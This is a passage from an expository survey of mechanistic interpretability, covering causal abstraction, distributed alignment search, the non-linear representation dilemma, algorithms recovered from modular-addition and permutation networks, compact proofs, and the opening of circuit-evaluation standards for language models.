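A definition of running a program is too weak if it only requires that we can pair a physical system's states with the program's states so that both go through them in the same order. Suppose a program alternates between ON and OFF. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same state twice, so call its states over four seconds $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we count $r_1$ and $r_3$ as ON, and $r_2$ and $r_4$ as OFF, the rock has run the program by this definition. With other pairings, it has also run every other four-step program. Geiger,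 Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, credit Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), who used the example of a wall that runs a word processor, with making such triviality arguments famous.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing must also hold for states that didn't occur. If the program has a stop command, some change to the rock must count as giving the command, and the rock must then stay in whatever state it is in. Someone who made up the pairing after watching the rock for four seconds has no reason to expect the rock to do this. Chalmers also required that a program state with several components, such as a digit and a carry, correspond to separate parts of the system that affect one another as the components do.

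Claims that a system implements a particular algorithm are hard to test on a brain but easier to test on a neural network, because an experimenter can set the network's activations to values they would never otherwise take and observe the effects.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's requirement into a definition. An algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. For example, one way to add three numbers is to compute $S = a + b$ and then return $S + c$. Anyone who claims that a network does this must supply an alignment map, which specifies where $S$ is in the activations and how to translate those activations into a number. Researchers don't have to search for the inputs and outputs, because the way people use the network already fixes what they mean.

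According to Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, an algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of a network $N$ under the alignment map $\tau$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ that $\tau$ can translate,

$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

For a network to implement an algorithm, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

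Nobody can try every intervention, and an arbitrary activation may not correspond to any value of $S$. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which are activation patching with a prediction from the algorithm. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 7, 9) as the source. On the source, $S$ is 11. Putting 11 in place of $S$ while the algorithm processes the base gives 11 + 3 = 14. The experimenter then copies the activation that supposedly holds $S$ from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. Other outputs would suggest that the activation holds something else:

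| What the copied activation holds | Network's output |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| $a$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $b + c$ | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| The whole sum | 20 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

One pair of inputs can mislead. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, an activation holding $a + b$ and one holding $b + c$ would both give 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree:

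$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{Z \leftarrow Z(x')}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ the source, $Z$ the part of the activations aligned with $S$, and $n$ the number of pairs.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the network computes $a + b$ at that point. If the activation held $a$ and $b$ separately, copying it would move both numbers and still give 14. To rule this out, the experimenter has to look for a smaller part of the activation that holds $a$ alone. A perfect score also doesn't single out one algorithm, since two different algorithms had perfect alignments in the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

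### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over several neurons, so that copying any one of them gives the wrong result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two hidden neurons and computes whether both of its inputs are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The answer is "true" if $o$ is positive. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are true. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the first variable with its value from the source should change the answer to "true".

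| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $o$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Copying $h_1$ fails because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the network behaves as the algorithm predicts. The network therefore implements the algorithm, but stores its variables along rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

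Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. It replaces the base activation with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_S R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $R$ is a rotation, $P_S$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to $S$, and $P_0$ keeps only the others. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

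Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. Given four items, the answer is "true" if $(w = x) = (y = z)$, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They trained a small network that solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it computes $w = x$ and $y = z$ before comparing the results. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that no alignment with sets of individual neurons worked.

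In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". An alignment with a variable for "the first word entails the second" also had an IIA of 100%. But the part of the activations aligned with this variable could be split into one piece for each word, so the model had stored the two words instead of the relation between them. The representations of $w = x$ and $y = z$ could not be split in this way, and this is much better evidence for the proposed algorithm than the perfect score alone.

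### Comparing prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Their variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price was within a given range, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

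*Interpretability at Scale: Identifying Causal Mechanisms in Alpaca* compares four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish them. Suppose the base asks whether $1 is between $2 and $6, and the source asks whether $9 is between $3 and $8. Both answers are no, but the source price is above its lower bound and the base price is below its upper bound. If Alpaca checks the bounds separately, copying "above the lower bound" from the source into the base should produce a yes. If it stores the range as a whole, copying the range should still produce a no, because $1 isn't between $3 and $8 either.

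| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower bound; below the upper bound | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary checks scored well only at certain layers and token positions, and the other two algorithms did not score well anywhere. This suggests that training the rotation cannot make just any algorithm fit, even though it has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues also report that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and instructions. They warn that low scores may mean only that the search failed, so the low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones.

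When Alpaca makes mistakes, it might be carrying out boundary checks imperfectly, or it might be perfectly carrying out a messier algorithm that includes those mistakes. This is the disjunction problem applied to algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the messier algorithm would be the more accurate abstraction. We might still prefer the simpler algorithm because it predicts more, or because it lets us say that the network misrepresents a price when it answers wrongly.

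### Any network, any algorithm

Rotations are only a small subset of the invertible functions, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them. This is true of text.
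2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the condition on different inputs almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The condition on outputs can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but apparently rarely does in practice.

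The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage gives every activation that occurs its own code number in every coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, while each coordinate can take uncountably many values. The coordinate assigned to $S$ then identifies the entire input, so in the second stage a lookup table can translate it into $a + b$.

The second stage of the proof deals with swaps, which leave the coordinates with code numbers from two different inputs, a mixture that never occurs naturally. The map can translate this mixture back into any unused activation, so the proof uses one for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In the addition example, the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 7, 9) could become an activation right next to the one for (5, 5, 4), for which the network already outputs 14. The network doesn't have to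 compute $a + b$, because the map has done the addition.

This is a version of the argument that a rock implements every finite-state automaton, but it still works under Chalmers's requirement that the mapping also hold for states that didn't occur. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it is a stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as maps. On hierarchical equality, linear maps had done much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which can't solve the task and so fall outside the theorem.

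The results for language models were more striking. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and the model must work out that Kristi gave something to Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

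One algorithm, which only stores the first of the four items in hierarchical equality, was hard to align, and no map scored much above 50%. A map trained on 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on 1.28 million examples couldn't exceed 55% even on those same examples. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it was probably too complicated for the invertible network to learn. The other algorithms were easy to align, although Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this difficulty as if it were general.

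The most damaging test, by Sutter and colleagues, used two networks whose algorithms they had chosen. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each be true when a particular pair of items matches. The formulas "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" and "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. One network was trained to hold the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer, and the other to hold the second formula's. With linear maps, the right formula scored nearly perfectly in each network, while the wrong one scored only about 0.75 and 0.65. With nonlinear maps, both formulas scored almost equally well in both networks.

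### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks encode the variables they use in linear subspaces, or at least that later layers can use only what is encoded that way. The experiment with $P$, $Q$ and $R$ is weak evidence for the remedy because Sutter and colleagues trained those networks to hold each value in its own set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to fit them. The Pythia results are better evidence. As training progressed, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps too may learn part of the task.

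Allowing only linear maps would miss an algorithm whose variables are encoded nonlinearly, as in the onion representations in small recurrent networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which are unlikely to find one. For the same reason, finding some variables with linear maps doesn't show that networks encode everything linearly.

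A more flexible version permits nonlinear maps but penalises complexity. It assumes that the encoding a network uses is among the simplest that fit. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe could learn the task by itself. They never agreed on how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two models share an algorithm without proposing what that algorithm is. The method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the models, and 0 means it always can.

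Sun and Toneva measure the similarity of two models by how well a linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six hand-written algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is a good result on a task where the right answer was known, but the method still relies on an assumption about encoding, so two models that ran the same algorithm on differently curved representations could look unrelated.

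### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting because it needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs. One could therefore accept any map, however complicated, as long as it works on inputs it was not trained on. This assumes that the network encodes a variable the same way across inputs, though the encoding can have any shape.

How much protection this gives depends on what is new in the test data. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training, and the maps still worked on random models. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, nonlinear maps still aligned perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. Presumably, the maps could only recognise particular names in the random model,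 whereas the trained model had something in common across names.

Testing on new names therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but it is less clear that testing on new inputs can distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network. When the researchers tested the maps for $P$, $Q$ and $R$ on newly generated items, nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong formula. A harder test might have ruled out that formula, but nobody has a general rule for how different the test inputs should be.

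The requirement can also be too strict. Suppose an image model counts handwritten digits and raised fingers with the same procedure but encodes the numbers differently in each setting. A map trained on digits would fail on fingers, and we would wrongly conclude the procedure was absent.

### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they allow that class to include every invertible function. With that class, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this result because each translation would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining anything.

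They illustrate the gap with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the final answer directly from all four items. The circuit also records whether the first two match, but never uses that record. We can define "the second two match" as "the record agrees with the final answer", which always gives the right value. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. However, to set "the first two match" to false, we have to replace the rule that computes the final answer, not just change a stored value. Few people would say the circuit solves the task by comparing pairs.

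On their view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour to the extent that it predicts what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the child should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. The circuit gives no such reason to expect success with new kinds of item. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

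This position assumes that some encodings are "native to how the system works" and that new inputs will be converted into those encodings. It doesn't assume that they are linear. Linear subspaces may be native to language models, while curves or other shapes may be native to some models or to brains. The definition leaves open which encodings are native, since that is an empirical question.

The position seems right about explanation, but under it the word "implements" conveys little. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses a robust method or a brittle shortcut is not helped by hearing that it implements both. The useful claim is that one of them predicts the model's behaviour where the other fails, and supporting it requires inputs on which their predictions differ. No such inputs exist for two algorithms that give the same answer to every possible input, like the two formulas for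 $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Choosing between those requires intervening on the network or training it further, and the interventions raise again the question of which maps to allow.

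## Modular addition: algorithms recovered from small networks

Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means dividing their sum by $p$ and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task has only $p^2$ possible inputs, so researchers can check a claim about a network on every input. They have recovered detailed algorithms for the task from trained networks, but have since had to revise their descriptions of these algorithms more than once.

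### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues, who first reported such late jumps in 2022, called them grokking.

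The jump happened only with weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight a little during training, or with some similar constraint. Varma and colleagues (2023) explain grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit forms more slowly but works with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Barez and colleagues note that this explanation correctly predicted two new effects. A network can lose its ability to generalise if it trains further on too few examples, and with an intermediate amount of data it may generalise only partly.

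### A trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network places the numbers on circles and adds angles. Let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind round the circle. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of $wa$ and $wb$, and the attention heads and neurons multiply them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
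$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights then score each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$. The network doesn't need to divide by $p$, because a full turn of the circle leaves the cosine unchanged.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$. With $k = 1$, this is the circle of weekdays again, where 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 is at (0.62, −0.78). The identities give

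$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.90)(0.62) - (0.43)(-0.78) \approx -0.22$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(0.62) + (-0.90)(-0.78) \approx 0.97$$

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2, the remainder of 9. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
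| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

For $p = 7$, the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. The lead grows because different wrong answers score highly at each frequency. For $p = 113$, a single frequency would give the runner-up a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

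### What each line of evidence rules out

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. We would not expect this pattern if the network treated the numbers as 113 unrelated labels. But the pattern shows only how the network encodes its inputs, not which algorithm it runs, because more than one algorithm can use the same encoding.

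The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' activations added up to roughly 44.6 times the product of the inputs' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The identity for the cosine of a sum requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. The neurons must therefore have combined the two inputs into the angle of their sum rather than just passing on two separate angles.

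For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged, so the network's performance probably doesn't depend mainly on the part of the activations that the formulas leave unexplained.

Ablation tests whether the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the other frequencies at once reduced the loss by 70%, so no leftover memorisation was helping the finished network. Removing the ten output directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

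Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to follow the network during training. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, while excluded loss removes only those five and uses the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. The network was therefore already coming to depend on the trigonometric circuit. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only later, as the network lost the memorised solution, so the circuit did not form suddenly at the moment of the jump. However, both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and they can't predict when a jump will happen.

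*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further, arguing that grokking only sharpens an algorithm already present. In networks without attention, the input weights formed nearly square waves, and the phase of each neuron's output wave was the sum of its two input phases. This relation largely survived even when many training labels were wrong and the network's accuracy was only 0.40%. An idealised network built from the phases of such networks reached 95.8%. The phase relation is real structure in the weights, but some of the idealised network's accuracy presumably comes from the clean waves, which the researchers supplied.

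### Clock and Pizza

The trigonometric algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do because the weights computed from one token scale the information copied from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally, and the network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly. They call the original algorithm the Clock and the one they found in this network the Pizza.

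The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two inputs:

$$\frac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, though some are on opposite sides of it. Doubling the angle brings the two sides together. This needs only absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for answer $c$ is then

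$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza less confident about inputs on opposite sides of the circle. These are all the pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, with $k=1$:

| Pair | Midpoint | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 | (−0.56, −0.70) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0, 2 | (0.39, 0.49) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3, 6 | (−0.14, −0.17) | 1 | 0.22 |

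Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference using distance irrelevance, which measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to how much it varies overall. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in an ordinary transformer. They also reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

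Another test measures whether small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ affect a score in the same way. The average cosine between the two effects was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 without. A high cosine can rule out the Clock, in which each input multiplies the other. It is weak evidence for the Pizza, because a network that weights both inputs equally will show this symmetry almost regardless of what it computes afterwards.

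As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms at once on different circles. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of deeper ones, met the strict standard for having circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future work.

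The account of the Pizza was also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues had established that the neurons double the angle by checking every input, without explaining how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and that the phases were spread fairly evenly round the circle. Summing over such neurons approximates an integral,

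$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

with each neuron contributing one rectangle under the curve. In the main network they studied, the sum was within 3–5% of the integral.

They also found that the scores of this supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better ($R^2 = 0.98$) than the Pizza formula (0.86), because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Inputs on opposite sides of one circle are close together on a circle with double the frequency, so the weak response helps on the pairs of inputs where the Pizza fails. A network can therefore use the Pizza's mechanism and still produce outputs that closely fit the Clock formula. Nanda and colleagues' finding that the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores is therefore, by itself, little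 evidence against a Pizza.

### One algorithm or several

According to the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number that fits both results. This method doesn't work for 59 or 113, which are prime, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks use an approximate version of it.

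Modulo 66, numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 form a coset. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has the same activation for any two numbers 6 apart, so it responds to exact cosets. Modulo 67, numbers 6 apart get nearly the same activation, and McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers that activate the neuron an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

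They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for $p = 113$ to give the right answer a lead of at least 0.4 with probability at least one half. Squaring $p$ raises the number of frequencies to eight. They also replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and accuracy usually did not fall. When $p$ was 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others.

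On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. That reasonably describes what they share, but the abstract algorithm leaves largely unspecified how the network combines $a$ and $b$, which is where the two differ. This difference also predicts which pairs a network will be unsure about. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the same idea. Each input lies on a circle, so the pair lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. All these networks map the torus to a circle of answers, but through different intermediate shapes.

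Researchers have also tried to explain why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on their initial sizes and on how well their phases line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that decomposing the weights into waves at the start assumes that waves are relevant, so it tries to derive them from the training data instead. McCracken and colleagues found that a one-layer network without a trainable embedding learns every possible frequency, but that adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They don't know why the number drops.

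### Composing permutations

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. A harder example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing one reordering and then another gives a third, and unlike in modular addition, the result can depend on which comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalised the trigonometric algorithm in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On their account, the network embeds $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer by

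$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In $S_5$, a typical coset of this kind contains the 24 reorderings that move a particular object to a particular place. The researchers proposed that the network finds the answer by ruling out cosets.

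*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that explains both observations. In the most commonly learned representation of $S_5$, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, one that $a$ moves and one that $b$ moves. Its input weights are combinations of matrix entries, as the representation account requires, and they are also constant on cosets, because 24 reorderings move a given vector to the same place. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons, which explains why networks learn it less often.

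Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Compact proofs

A stricter test of an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that running a network on every input always proves its accuracy. This takes no understanding of the network, but it is slow. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and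 simplicity.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the one just below it, then copying what they attend to. The more of this explanation a proof used, the shorter it was, but the weaker its guarantee:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
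|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately and ignore the order of the numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for networks that the explanation described more accurately.

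Wu and colleagues used the method to compare explanations of $S_5$ networks. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then bounds how much the real scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than this bound. The explanation based on sets of vectors guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

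A guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a proof may do so too pessimistically. Yip and colleagues could guarantee only that the error in their integral was below 48–70%, when it was actually 3–5%. A strong guarantee is stronger evidence for an explanation. The lookup tables that let any algorithm fit any network under causal abstraction would not shorten the proof, since checking one would take as long as running every input. But the proof concerns the network's accuracy, so it can't distinguish between two explanations that give equally short proofs and equally good guarantees.

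### From small networks to language models

Gross and colleagues found that small errors compound when a proof passes through several matrices. When they approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee was useless even for one layer. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Proofs about text are also difficult because nobody has formally defined a correct continuation for most sentences.

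The trigonometric algorithm may not carry over to language models either. Llama represents weekdays in a circle but apparently adds in base 10. In a later forum comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, Nanda said that people took too much interest in the Fourier algorithm and in grokking. The analysis took a great deal of manual effort for a network with one task and one circuit, and it depended on Fourier transforms, which suit modular addition because its answers repeat. Researchers rarely know in advance which mathematical form will make a language model's weights look simple.

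The problems with the early explanations seem more likely to recur. The Clock formula fitted the outputs of a network that used the Pizza mechanism, and interventions supported an explanation based on cosets that left out much of the structure. Researchers noticed these problems because they could check every input and train hundreds of copies of the network, neither of which is practical with a large language model.

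There is some evidence that a small model can stand in for a large one. Sun and Toneva applied their similarity score to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to share an algorithm, which supports interpreting the smaller one first, at least on this task. But both models were trained on text, so we can't infer from this result whether a network trained only to add is a good guide to a language model.

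## Circuits in language models

Unlike a network trained only to add, a language model uses the same weights for grammar, arithmetic, rhyme and everything else it can do. Researchers who want to know how it does one thing must therefore first find the circuit responsible, meaning the components and connections involved. The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Sun and Toneva used this kind of sentence in their comparison.

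### Three standards

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described that circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and proposed three standards for judging it. Let $F(X)$ be the average score on the task when the components in $X$ work normally and every other component is ablated. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$.

- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
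- *Completeness*: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
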